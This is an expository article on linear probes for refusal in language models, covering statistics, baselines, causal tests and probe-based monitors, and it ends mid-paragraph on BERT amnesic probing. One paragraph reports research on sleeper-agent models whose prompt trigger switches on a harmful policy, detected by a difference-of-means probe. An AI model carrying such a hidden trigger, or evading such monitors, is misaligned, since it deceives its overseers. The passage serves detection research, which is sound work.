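# Linear probes for refusal and other behaviours, and what 70 percent accuracy establishes

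## What a linear probe measures and what a causal test adds

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a neural network's activations, the numbers the network computes between input and output. The probe tests whether these activations carry information about some property, such as a word's part of speech or a statement's truth. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks produce their outputs, use probes to argue about what a model represents and to build monitors that raise an alarm while a model runs.

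Suppose a probe uses a chat model's activations to predict whether the model will refuse a request, and its accuracy is 70 percent. This shows at least that something in the activations correlates with refusal in the data used. The probe's accuracy alone does not show that the model has an internal representation of "I will refuse this request", much less that its refusals depend on whatever the probe picked up.

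The linear probe got its name from Alain and Bengio (2016), who, in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, attached classifiers to every layer of image-recognition networks and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a machine. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, their probes misclassified 99 percent of images from the raw input and 31 percent after the last block of layers, and the error rate fell at almost every step between. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, traces the idea to two 2015 papers that trained classifiers on word embeddings, the fixed vectors that represented words in earlier language systems.

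### From activations to a score

Today's chat models are mostly transformers, networks that process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) through a stack of layers. At each token position a transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for AI safety, write the step from one layer to the next as

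h_ℓ = h_ℓ₋₁ + Attn_ℓ(h_ℓ₋₁) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Attn is the attention module, which moves information between token positions. MLP is a small feed-forward network that transforms the vector at each position separately, and h′ is the stream after attention adds its output. For probes, an activation is the vector h at one layer and one token position. A refusal probe could use the activation at the last token of the request, before the model has written anything.

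The probe multiplies each coordinate of h by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a cutoff:

score = w·h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

The probe predicts a refusal if the score is positive and an answer if it is negative. The vector w is a direction in activation space, and b sets where along that direction the prediction changes. The boundary between the two predictions is flat and perpendicular to w.

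There are two usual ways to find w. Logistic regression turns the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), and adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the known labels as closely as possible. As Alain and Bengio point out, this problem is convex, so the search cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. The difference-of-means method needs no search. It sets w to the average activation of the refused requests minus that of the answered ones, and the cutoff can go halfway between the two averages.

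Logistic regression and the difference of means can give different directions from the same data. Logistic regression may put weight on a coordinate whose average is the same in both classes, because that coordinate helps cancel noise in another one, whereas the difference of means gives it no weight. So the direction that predicts best may not be the best one for changing the model's behaviour.

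Papers on probes often report two measures, accuracy and AUROC. Accuracy is the share of examples the probe labels correctly at one fixed cutoff. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. For example, if a probe gives three refused requests scores of 9, 7 and 4, and three answered requests scores of 6, 3 and 1, the refused request scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. The same probe's accuracy is 83 percent with a cutoff of 3.5, 67 percent with a cutoff of 5, and 50 percent with a cutoff of 10, because it then predicts that every request will be answered.

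A probe's accuracy doesn't mean much on its own. Belinkov gives the example of a hypothetical probe that scores 87.8. He says whether that is high or low depends on whether it is compared with a classifier that always guesses the most common label, a probe on a randomised network, or the best achievable score on the task.

### Separable, decodable, used

Researchers cite probe scores to support three easily confused claims: that the two classes are linearly separable, that the property is decodable, and that the model uses that property.

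Two sets of activations are linearly separable if some flat boundary divides them without error. This is easy to achieve in a space of thousands of dimensions. If the points have no accidental alignments, a flat boundary in d dimensions can realise any labelling of up to d + 1 points, and for large d it can realise nearly every random labelling of somewhat fewer than 2d points. A researcher with 1,000 requests and activations of 4,000 coordinates will therefore find a perfect boundary even if the labels came from coin flips. Alain and Bengio warned that a probe with too many features can overfit, which would leave its measurements "entirely meaningless". Only scores on examples the probe was not trained on are informative. Alain and Bengio also speak loosely of a "degree" of linear separability. Strictly, two sets are either separable or not, and a probe that gets 30 percent of new requests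 wrong has not separated the classes.

Decodability is the weaker and more useful notion. A property is decodable if a probe can predict it from activations better than chance on examples it wasn't trained on. If the test set is large enough and has equal numbers of refused and answered requests, 70 percent accuracy shows that refusal is decodable.

The later layers of a transformer compute the first token of the reply only from the activations of the layer before them, so those activations, taken over all token positions, must contain whatever determines how the reply begins. Beyond this, a successful probe shows that a weighted sum of the activations at one position is enough to read some of that information. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a photograph of a lion, printed once as an image and once as raw file code. The code holds at least as much information, but a person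 could recognise the lion quickly only from the image.

A probe can decode a property easily even when the network has learned nothing. In one experiment with probes on an untrained network for handwritten digits, the early layers cut the probe's error from 8 percent to 2 percent with random weights. Random transformations of the input can make a property easier to decode, and this also helps probes on trained models.

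The score also does not show which property the probe detects. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, give the example of a probe for whether a text is French. If the French texts in the data are disproportionately about men, the probe can learn to detect that as well. A confound is a property that correlates with the label and lets a probe succeed without detecting the intended property. If the refused requests in a dataset are longer than the answered ones, for example, a "refusal probe" may be measuring length.

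Decodability is enough for some purposes, such as monitoring, which requires detecting a behaviour but not explaining how the model produces it. Barez and colleagues describe an example from MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), who studied "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger in the prompt switches on a harmful policy. They asked the model whether it was doing something dangerous, recorded its activations with "yes" and with "no" as the answer, and took the difference between the two means. The resulting direction separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it with an AUROC above 0.99.

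A model causally uses a decoded property if changing that property inside the model changes its output. Accurate decoding is weak evidence of causal use, because activations can hold leftovers of earlier processing that no later layer uses. In an experiment that Belinkov reviews, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data in which every example had the same value of some linguistic property, so the property could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict it from the activations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists the same limitation among the field's unsolved problems, noting that probes detect correlations, while researchers would like to find causal variables.

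### The linear representation hypothesis

Researchers prefer linear probes because of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network represents a concept as a direction in activation space. If so, how far an activation extends along that direction measures the concept, and adding the direction to the activation strengthens it. The strong version of the hypothesis covers every feature a network uses, while the weak version covers only some.

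Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 5 papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" up to 2022 and 612 by the end of 2025. They complain, with some justice, that the weak version, which says that some concepts are represented linearly, is close to unfalsifiable. A defender can answer any counterexample, such as days of the week that lie on a circle, by saying that the hypothesis didn't cover that concept.

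Park and colleagues distinguish three versions of the hypothesis. In the measurement version, a linear probe can read the concept. In the intervention version, adding a vector changes the concept in the output and leaves other concepts alone. The third version says that the differences within word pairs such as king and queen all lie along one line. They prove that the versions coincide under a suitable choice of geometry. However, the proof covers only the last layer, directly before the model picks a word, and Lee and colleagues object that researchers mostly probe the middle layers. The theorem therefore does not justify causal conclusions from a refusal probe at a middle layer.

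*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes linear representation, where features enter an activation as directions, from linear accessibility, where a linear read-out can recover them. It shows that non-linear decoding can achieve more than linear decoding. A linear probe may therefore fail to detect a feature that is stored as a direction.

Lee and colleagues propose a definition of linear representation that is relative to a model, a location inside it, a feature and a distribution of inputs. The representation exists if some linear read-out keeps the expected error at or below a tolerance ε, which the researcher chooses. When accuracy is the measure, the expected error is one minus the accuracy, so a probe at 70 percent establishes a linear representation if ε is 0.3 but not if it is 0.2. The definition has a separate clause for causal use, which requires that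 a specified intervention on the representation produce the matching change in the model's behaviour.

### Steering, ablation and patching

Steering adds a chosen vector v to the activations while the model runs, changing h to h + αv, where α sets the strength. The vector is often a difference of means, but it can also be the w of a trained probe. If the model then refuses requests it would otherwise have answered, adding the vector is sufficient to cause refusal at that layer and strength. The best-known example is the refusal direction, which is the difference between the mean activations on harmful and harmless requests. Barez and colleagues caution that a steering vector can disturb several features at once or produce the behaviour through a mechanism the model does not normally use. A large α makes this worse because it can push activations to values that no real input would produce.

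Directional ablation removes the component of the activation that lies along w:

h̃ = h − ((h·w)/‖w‖²) w

After this step, w·h̃ is zero for every input, so the probe gives every request the same score, b. If the refusals also disappear, refusal needed something along that direction, so ablation can provide evidence of necessity. If behaviour stays the same, the model may still have been using the component, because, as Barez and colleagues note, it may also hold the information elsewhere or reach the output by another path.

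Activation patching replaces an activation with the one from another input. The researcher runs the model on a request that it refuses, saves the activation at some layer and position, then runs the model on a harmless request that it answers and substitutes the saved activation. The researcher can also swap only the component along w. If the model now refuses the harmless request, the patched values are sufficient for refusal in that setting. One advantage of patching over steering is that the inserted values come from the model's own processing of a real input. The researcher still has to choose the layer and position, and a poor choice can hide an effect.

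### A network with two coordinates

A simple example shows how much a probe score and a causal test can differ. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, (h₁, h₂). The activation is (1, 1) for every request the network refuses and (−1, −1) for every request it answers. The network refuses if h₂ is above zero, and h₁ has no effect on the output.

A probe with w = (1, 0) and b = 0 uses only the first coordinate, which is a copy of the label, so its accuracy is 100 percent and its AUROC is 1. Setting that coordinate to zero changes the activations to (0, 1) and (0, −1), but the network refuses and answers exactly as before. Adding 5 to the first coordinate or patching it from one request to another doesn't change the network's behaviour either. If the second coordinate is set to zero instead, the refusals stop.

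In practice researchers don't know in advance which coordinates matter, so they work with the whole activation. A successful ablation then shows that some part of the direction affects the behaviour, but not that most of it does. If the idle copy is ten times as large, for example, the activations are (10, 1) and (−10, −1), and the difference of means is (20, 2), which points almost entirely along the idle coordinate. Ablating this direction still sends both activations to (0, 0) and abolishes refusal, because it removes the small component that matters along with the large one that does not.

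If the original activations stay the same but the output rule changes so that the network refuses when either coordinate is above zero, deleting the first coordinate still changes nothing, because the second settles every case. But patching the first coordinate of a refused request into an answered one produces the activation (1, −1), which the network refuses. An experimenter who ran only the ablation would conclude that the first coordinate is unused under both rules, which is wrong for the new rule.

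## A refusal probe that scores 70 percent, worked through in numbers

Suppose a researcher tests a refusal probe on new prompts, half of which the chat model refuses, and the probe classifies 70 percent of them correctly. Experiments of this kind are common. *How well do truth probes generalise?*, which compares probes for true and false statements, normally trains each probe on 400 questions and tests it on 2,000.

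### The number of test prompts

A probe that has found nothing is right on each prompt with probability one half. If the prompts are independent, it gets at least k of n right with probability

P(X ≥ k) = [C(n, k) + C(n, k+1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k prompts out of n. With 20 prompts there are 1,048,576 possible patterns of right and wrong answers, and 60,460 of them contain 14 or more right answers. A useless probe therefore reaches 70 percent with probability 0.058, just above the conventional limit of 5 percent. With more prompts, luck quickly stops being a plausible explanation.

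| Test prompts | Correct | Probability of at least this score by guessing | 95 percent interval for the true accuracy | Lowest score that passes the 5 percent test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 0.058 | 48 to 85 percent | 15 (75 percent) |
| 100 | 70 | 0.00004 | 60 to 78 percent | 59 (59 percent) |
| 1,000 | 700 | below 10⁻³⁶ | 67 to 73 percent | 527 (52.7 percent) |

The intervals come from Wilson's method, which includes every possible true accuracy p within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, where the standard error is √(p(1−p)/n). Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) computed the lower end of this interval for each probe score in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* because they had only 50 test images per class. With two classes, or 100 images, a score of 70 percent would have a lower bound of 60 percent.

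The researcher uses the probability to judge whether the probe decodes anything, and the interval to estimate how accurate it is. With 1,000 prompts, she can be practically certain that the probe decodes something and that it is wrong about three times in ten. A larger test set would make the estimate more precise but would not improve the probe's accuracy.

The formula also assumes that the prompts are independent, but prompts in a dataset often aren't. If 1,000 prompts come from 20 templates, each filled in with 50 different objects, the probe may get all the prompts from a given template right or all of them wrong. The real interval could then be almost as wide as the one for 20 prompts.

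### The best of 32 layers

Researchers rarely know in advance which layer to probe. They usually train one probe per layer and often report the best. In a model with 32 layers and no refusal signal anywhere, the probability that at least one probe gets 14 of 20 prompts right would be

1 − (1 − 0.058)³² ≈ 0.85

if the layers were independent. Under the same assumption, the best layer would have to get 17 of 20 right, or 85 percent, before luck became an unlikely explanation at the 5 percent level.

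With 100 prompts, the probability that any of the 32 useless probes reaches 70 percent is only about 0.1 percent, so layer selection alone no longer plausibly explains such a score. It can still inflate the measured accuracy of probes that work. If all 32 probes had a true accuracy of 70 percent and made their errors independently, the best would score close to 79 percent on average.

Real layers are far from independent, because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. The activation after layer 15 is mostly the activation after layer 14 with a modest change, so probes at neighbouring layers tend to make the same mistakes. If all 32 probes made identical predictions, the probability of reaching 70 percent by luck on 20 prompts would fall back to 5.8 percent. If they behaved like five independent probes, it would be 26 percent. The true figure is between 5.8 and 85 percent, depending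 on how similar the probes' predictions are.

A permutation test can measure it. The researcher shuffles the labels "refused" and "answered" among the prompts, retrains all 32 probes, and records the best score. She repeats this 1,000 times and counts how often the best score on shuffled labels equals or exceeds the best score on the real labels. Shuffling breaks the link between activations and labels but leaves the activations unchanged, so the correlation between layers is the same in every repetition. *Spatial frequency supports the emergence of categorical representations in visual cortex*, a study of brain recordings, applies this method with 1,000 shuffles per person and takes the maximum accuracy across all tests.

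A cruder correction divides the 5 percent limit by the number of tests. *HD-EEG Based Classification of Motor-Imagery Related Activity in Patients* does this for 14 comparisons with 300 trials each, which raises the required accuracy from about 56 to about 58 percent. The increase is small because each comparison has many trials. With 20 prompts and 32 layers, the same correction raises the required accuracy by ten points.

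The simplest remedy is to choose the layer on one set of prompts and report its score on another. Theodoridis and colleagues do this with their probes' learning rate, picking the rate with the best accuracy on a validation set and reporting only the accuracy on separate test images. If the researcher picks the layer the same way, the binomial arithmetic holds again, because the researcher scores only one probe on the test prompts.

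A classifier's accuracy can fall to chance on new data. In *Machine learning classification of active viewing of pain and non-pain images*, Mari, Ali and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on EEG, electrical activity recorded at the scalp, to tell whether a person was looking at a picture that showed pain. In cross-validation, where each part of the data takes a turn as the test set, accuracy was 61 percent for scenes and 67 percent for faces. Neither classifier beat chance on recordings from 27 participants in a second session at least six weeks later. Selection may explain part of the drop, because the team followed the procedure of an earlier experiment by Mari, Henderson and colleagues (2023), who used cross-validated accuracy to choose the number of features and the classifier's settings. But people's brain signals and the fit of the EEG cap also change between sessions. A similar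 problem arises for a refusal probe when a user writes prompts unlike those in the researcher's dataset.

### Baselines other than 50 percent

All these calculations assume the model refuses exactly half the prompts. If it refuses 70 percent of them, a probe that ignores the activations and always predicts refusal also scores 70 percent. *One axis and two features*, a write-up of an interpretability puzzle, prefers AUROC to accuracy for this reason, since always guessing the more common class would be 90 percent accurate on a 90 to 10 split. *α-TCAV* (2026) notes that the error of this constant guess goes to zero as the split becomes more extreme.

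With such an imbalance, a probe that detects a real signal can score little or no better than a constant guess. A probe that is right on 70 percent of refused prompts and 70 percent of answered ones has an accuracy of 70 percent whatever the mix. If the model refuses 70 percent of the prompts, always guessing refusal is just as accurate, and it uses no activations. The researcher can improve the probe's accuracy by moving the cutoff so that it predicts more refusals. If the scores in both classes follow bell curves of equal width, the best cutoff raises accuracy to about 75 percent, five points above the constant guess.

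Theodoridis and colleagues correct for chance with the formula

a′ = (a − c) / (1 − c)

where a is the observed accuracy and c the accuracy of random guessing; they set negative values to zero. On balanced refusal data, 70 percent becomes (0.70 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.40. With five equally common classes, where guessing gives 20 percent, the same 70 percent becomes 0.63. And if c is the score of the constant guess on prompts that the model refuses 70 percent of the time, the result is zero.

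Even when the classes are balanced, a probe can score well on an untrained network, as with the handwritten digits. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) describes probes for a large set of concept contrasts. On the residual stream of an untrained network, their median accuracy on held-out examples was 65 percent. On its hidden units, which were used for a smaller group of contrasts, the median was 80 percent. Accuracy fell to 50 percent with shuffled labels, so these results were not due to chance. A score of 70 percent falls between the two medians, so without a comparison to an untrained network, it is poor evidence that training taught the model anything about refusal.

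Probes on the trained versions of that network had a median accuracy of 99.8 percent or more, and none scored below 90. Next to those results, 70 percent would look like a failure. Refusal may be harder to decode than those contrasts, so the standard has to come from comparable tasks and models. Researchers also use control tasks, which measure how much a probe can learn by itself, and text-only baselines, which measure how well the wording of a prompt alone predicts its label.

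### Bits, overlap and AUROC

Before the probe makes its prediction, a balanced set of prompts leaves one bit of uncertainty about each: refused or answered. If the probe is right with probability p in both classes, its prediction removes

I = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of this uncertainty. For p = 0.7 this is 0.12 bits, so 88 percent of the uncertainty remains. At 80 percent accuracy the figure is 0.28 bits, at 90 percent 0.53, and at 99 percent 0.92.

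The probe's yes-or-no predictions supply only 0.12 bits per prompt, despite a chance-corrected accuracy of 0.40, because the user can't tell which predictions are reliable. A device that gave the right answer in 40 percent of cases and flipped a coin in the rest would also be right 70 percent of the time. It would supply 0.4 bits per prompt if it marked which answers were coin flips, but only 0.12 if it didn't. A probe's score provides some of this information, since extreme scores are usually more reliable than scores near the cutoff. The full score can therefore carry more information than the yes-or-no prediction.

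To convert accuracy into AUROC, one needs an assumption about how the scores are distributed. *Concept activation vectors* (2025) models them as two normal distributions, one per class, and puts the best cutoff where the two curves cross. If the curves have the same width σ and their means lie d′σ apart, the cutoff halfway between the means gives

accuracy = Φ(d′/2) and AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The √2 appears because AUROC compares two random scores, and the difference between them varies more than either score alone.

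An accuracy of 70 percent requires d′ = 1.05, which gives an AUROC of 0.77. An AUROC of 0.70 requires only d′ = 0.74, which corresponds to an accuracy of 64 percent and about 0.06 bits. Two papers that both report "0.70" may therefore describe probes of quite different strength. If one reports accuracy and the other reports AUROC, the AUROC result is weaker.

The conversion fails if the curves have a different shape, for example because refusals form two clusters, one of blatantly harmful requests and one of borderline requests. It also fails if the cutoff is in the wrong place. Suppose every refused prompt scores above every answered one, but the cutoff is so low that the probe also predicts a refusal for 60 percent of the answered prompts. Accuracy on balanced data is then only 70 percent, even though the probe ranks the prompts perfectly and has an AUROC of 1.

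With a well-placed cutoff, 70 percent accuracy means that the scores of the two classes overlap heavily. In the bell-curve model, 60 percent of the area under one curve also lies under the other. The probe has decoded refusal, since it clearly beats chance, but it has not separated the classes. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which describes probes for errors, treats "linearly decodable" and "linearly separable" as the same thing, and on that usage a 70 percent probe would count as a failure. A different direction might also separate the classes better, so the overlap in this probe's scores only suggests that the classes overlap in the activations.

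### Why perfect training accuracy means nothing here

The probe's score on its own training prompts is no help either. In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out how many ways of labelling a set of points a flat boundary can reproduce. For N points in d dimensions with no accidental alignments, and a boundary that need not pass through the origin, the number is

2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)]

out of 2ᴺ possible labellings. Four corners of a square give N = 4 and d = 2, so the number is 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 out of 16. The two exceptions are the labellings that put diagonally opposite corners in the same class, which no straight line can do.

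Dividing Cover's number by 2ᴺ gives the probability that N − 1 coin flips produce at most d heads. With 400 training prompts and activations of 4,096 coordinates, this probability is 1, because 399 flips can't produce more than 4,096 heads. A linear probe could therefore reach 100 percent training accuracy regardless of which prompts the model refused.

The chance that a linear boundary can perfectly separate randomly labelled prompts falls to one half only when N reaches 2(d + 1), or 8,194 prompts. With 400 prompts, the researcher would have to reduce the activations to 199 coordinates to get the same chance. If she reduced them to 50 coordinates without using the labels, a perfect boundary would be strong evidence, because 399 coin flips practically never give 50 heads or fewer. Activations that lie exactly in a space of fewer dimensions have the same effect, since only those dimensions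 count. But even slight irregular variation in the other directions restores the full number of dimensions, even if that variation has almost nothing to do with refusal.

When a boundary separates the training examples perfectly, plain logistic regression can always improve its fit by making the weights larger, so there is no best finite solution. Researchers usually add a penalty on large weights. The strength of the penalty then affects which of the many perfect boundaries the probe comes close to, and those boundaries can perform very differently on new prompts.

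### Where thresholds come from

An accuracy threshold can rule out luck or mark the point where predictions become good enough for some use. These two purposes are largely unrelated, but research on brain signals has used 70 percent for both.

A 2015 paper by Combrisson and Jerbi is the usual reference for ruling out luck. According to *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers*, a guide to the analysis of psychiatric brain scans, they showed that classifiers can reach 70 percent accuracy on small two-class datasets even when the labels are meaningless. They recommend tests that account for the number of samples. *From pronounced to imagined*, a study of speech decoding, uses a binomial threshold of this kind: for 80 samples and two classes, a standard software function gives a threshold of 47 correct answers, or 58.75 percent. For 20 samples, the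 same function gives 14, or 70 percent. A classifier has to exceed the threshold, so 14 of 20 falls short and 15 is enough.

Such thresholds depend on the number of trials. In *See, Hear, or Feel*, people used their brain activity to choose one of four answers, so guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. The threshold was 33 percent with 72 trials and 44 percent with 18. No single percentage can therefore serve as the significance threshold for all probes.

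If a researcher only wants to know whether two conditions differ, a significant result may be enough. *Decoding event-related potentials* makes this point about what it calls decoding for interpretation, where a classifier performs well if its accuracy is significantly above chance, even if it is far from perfect. By that standard, 53 percent on 1,000 balanced prompts is a positive result. It would show that the activations contain some trace of refusal, or of something correlated with refusal, but it would show very little about how strong that trace is.

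The 70 percent criterion for usefulness comes from work on brain-computer interfaces, which let people control a device with their brain signals. Kauhanen, Jylänki and colleagues (2007), in *EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interface for Tetraplegics*, trace it to Perelmouter and Birbaumer, who in 2000 put the accuracy needed to control a binary language program at about 70 percent. Such a program lets the user write through a series of two-way choices. In a simplified example where the user needs five choices in a row to pick one of 32 symbols, 70 percent accuracy per choice gives the right symbol only 17 percent of the time, and 90 percent accuracy gives it 59 percent. Whether the user can still write depends on how the program handles corrections.

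Later researchers adopted 70 percent as a general threshold. Gembler, Stawicki and Volosyak (2015), in *Autonomous Parameter Adjustment for SSVEP-Based BCIs with a Novel BCI Wizard*, write that the field often uses it to decide who is "BCI-illiterate", meaning unable to control a brain-computer interface. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2019), in *EEG dataset and OpenBMI toolbox for three BCI paradigms*, set the threshold at 70 percent for interfaces based on imagined movement and at 90 percent for two types based on responses to visual stimuli. They took both values from the upper end of ranges in earlier papers and gave no derivation. By these criteria, 54 percent of users failed with imagined movement, compared with 10 or 11 percent with each of the other two types.

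Kauhanen and colleagues' own experiment shows that the criterion fits even a simple interface only loosely. Six men with paralysed arms and legs tried to move a circle to the left or right of a screen by attempting a hand movement every two seconds. The classifier recognised the best participant's attempts with 79 percent accuracy, and those of the next two with 69 and 61 percent. In their last test session, the participants at 69 and 61 percent each moved the circle to the wrong side only once, because a game combined up to ten attempts and most individual errors cancelled out. But combining attempts slowed communication. The participant at 69 percent transmitted 3.1 bits a minute, which the researchers considered practical, while the one at 61 percent transmitted about one bit a minute, which they considered too slow.

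Using several token positions can also make a probe more accurate. Lee and colleagues, in their survey of the linear representation hypothesis, note that modern probes often combine activations this way. If 11 independent predictions are each right 70 percent of the time, their majority is right 92 percent of the time. Token positions in one conversation are not independent, so the real gain would be smaller, but a probe's accuracy at a single token may still understate how accurate a monitor could be over a whole reply.

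No interpretability paper seems to derive a 70 percent rule for probes. Papers mostly describe the required accuracy in words. *Concept activation vectors* states that "high" accuracy may mean that the network has encoded the concept. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) examines whether a probe can "effectively" separate the examples. Theodoridis and colleagues use probe accuracy to distinguish cases where a model lacks visual information from cases where it has the information and still answers wrongly, but they set no number for low or high accuracy. If a researcher concludes that a model represents refusal because a probe passed 70 percent, that threshold is best treated as a convention.

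A convention can stop researchers from choosing a threshold after seeing the results. That is a fair reason to fix some number in advance, but not to choose 70. The requirement of a writing program doesn't justify 70 either, because it concerns how many errors a user can tolerate. A low score is the probe's failure if the model represents refusal clearly at a layer the researcher did not probe, or in a form that a linear probe can't read. Gembler and colleagues report a similar complaint about the term "BCI illiteracy", which attributes the failure to the user when the software may be at fault.

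### A monitor at 70 percent

Monitoring gives a threshold a definite purpose, and its demands are often much stricter than 70 percent. Suppose a company runs the refusal probe on 10,000 requests, of which the model will refuse 1 percent. The probe's sensitivity, the share of refusals it flags, is 70 percent, and so is its specificity, the share of other requests it leaves alone. Of the 100 refusals it flags 70. Of the 9,900 other requests it wrongly flags 30 percent, or 2,970. The precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is

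70 / (70 + 2,970) ≈ 2.3 percent

so about 42 false alarms come with every correct one. A monitor that never raised an alarm would have an accuracy of 99 percent, and this one has 70. Neither figure gives much idea of which would be more useful.

Raising the cutoff improves precision, but the probe then misses most of the refusals. If the scores follow the two bell curves from before, a cutoff that flags only 1 percent of the other requests catches about 10 of the 100 refusals and produces 99 false alarms, so precision rises only to roughly 9 percent. To catch 70 refusals with no more than 70 false alarms, the probe would need an AUROC of about 0.98.

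Methods for setting the cutoff can hide this problem. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* uses Youden's rule, which picks the cutoff with the largest sum of sensitivity and specificity, and multiplies that cutoff by 0.7 to get a looser one. (This 0.7 applies to the probe's score, not its accuracy.) Youden's rule doesn't account for how rare the behaviour is. For the refusal probe, it would put the cutoff halfway between the curves, which produces the 2,970 false alarms.

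The probe could still work as a first filter. It flags 3,040 of the 10,000 requests, so a slower, more accurate check would have to examine less than a third of the traffic. The 30 refusals the probe misses would never reach that check.

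## Grammar in BERT and counting in a vision model

A probe can score far above chance on activations that merely identify the input, because it can learn the task by itself. Researchers studying grammar in older language models ran into this problem first. They measured how much a probe could learn by itself by training it on random labels, and later deleted grammatical information from a model to see whether its predictions got worse. They found that the model did not use some properties that a probe decoded easily. In a small vision model that counts objects, by contrast, activations with poor probe scores control the answer.

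### Random tags for every word

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes on ELMo, a language model made of recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time. For each word, the probe predicted one of 45 part-of-speech tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. A probe can get many of these tags right by identifying the word and memorising its usual tag. "The" is almost always a determiner, so a probe that can identify "the" from the activation can tag it correctly even if ELMo has no representation of determiners.

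Hewitt and Liang built a control task to measure this kind of memorisation. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, with each tag about as frequent as in the real data. A word kept the same tag everywhere it occurred, so "dog" might be tagged as a preposition in every sentence. These tags follow no grammatical rule, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

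| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (percent) | Random tags (percent) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, limited to 10 dimensions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gained a tenth of a point on the real tags, but it could also memorise most of the random ones, so its accuracy is poor evidence about ELMo. The linear probe also memorised many random tags, getting 71 percent of them right on tens of thousands of words in sentences it had not seen. That score is too high to be luck, but because the tags are meaningless, the probe only needed to have been trained on the same words. A score of about 70 percent on new examples can therefore be highly statistically significant and still reflect memorisation.

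Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe's accuracy was 97.2 percent on ELMo's first layer, 96.6 on its second, and 96.3 on an untrained network that received ELMo's word vectors. But selectivity was highest on the second layer, at 31.4 points, compared with 26.0 on the first layer and 20.6 on the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes can identify words less easily from the second layer and so have to rely more on what ELMo has learned about grammar. They compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials, rather than to thermometers, as Alain and Bengio do.

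The control task has drawn two objections. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one tag in the control task, so the best way to solve the control task is pure memorisation. Selectivity therefore compares two tasks that differ in more than whether their labels are meaningful. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where selectivity was misleading. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.5 percent on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that accuracy on random tags comes from the probe alone. The probe can memorise a word's tag only if it can identify the word from its activation, so the control score also depends on the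 activations.

Refusal is a property of a whole request, so there is no vocabulary to randomise, and the researcher has to decide which shortcut to control for. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by reading only a state's position. One control task gives every state at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The probes' AUROC was higher with real labels than with shuffled ones, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B. A similar control for a refusal probe could use one random label for each prompt template or topic.

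Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with a measure of effort. Suppose two people both have the activations, but only one has the labels and wants to send them to the other. She can describe a probe and then send whatever information the probe's predictions leave out. The total cost in bits is

L = L(θ) − Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | hᵢ)

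where L(θ) is the cost of describing the probe's weights and p_θ(yᵢ | hᵢ) is the probability the probe gives to the correct label. A complicated probe costs more to describe, which makes memorisation expensive. On ELMo's word vectors, a nonlinear probe scored 93.7 percent on the real tags and 96.3 on the random ones, so accuracy favoured the meaningless task. The description length favoured the real one, with 163,000 bits against 267,000.

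A 70 percent refusal probe does badly by this measure. If it always gives a probability of 0.7 to the label it predicts, sending 1,000 balanced labels takes 881 bits instead of 1,000. The probe therefore saves bits overall only if its own description takes fewer than 119.

### Deleting grammar from BERT

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses the information a probe can decode from it. BERT is a transformer trained to fill in missing words from the context on both sides. They trained a linear probe to predict a grammatical property from BERT's final-layer activations. Then they removed the directions the probe used, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated both steps until a new probe was at most one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common label. Finally, they passed the remaining activations to BERT's word-prediction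 layer and measured how many words it still predicted correctly.

Removing hundreds of directions would damage the activations even if BERT never used the property. As a control, Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions. They report these results for text in which BERT can see every word, where its accuracy before any removal was 94 percent:

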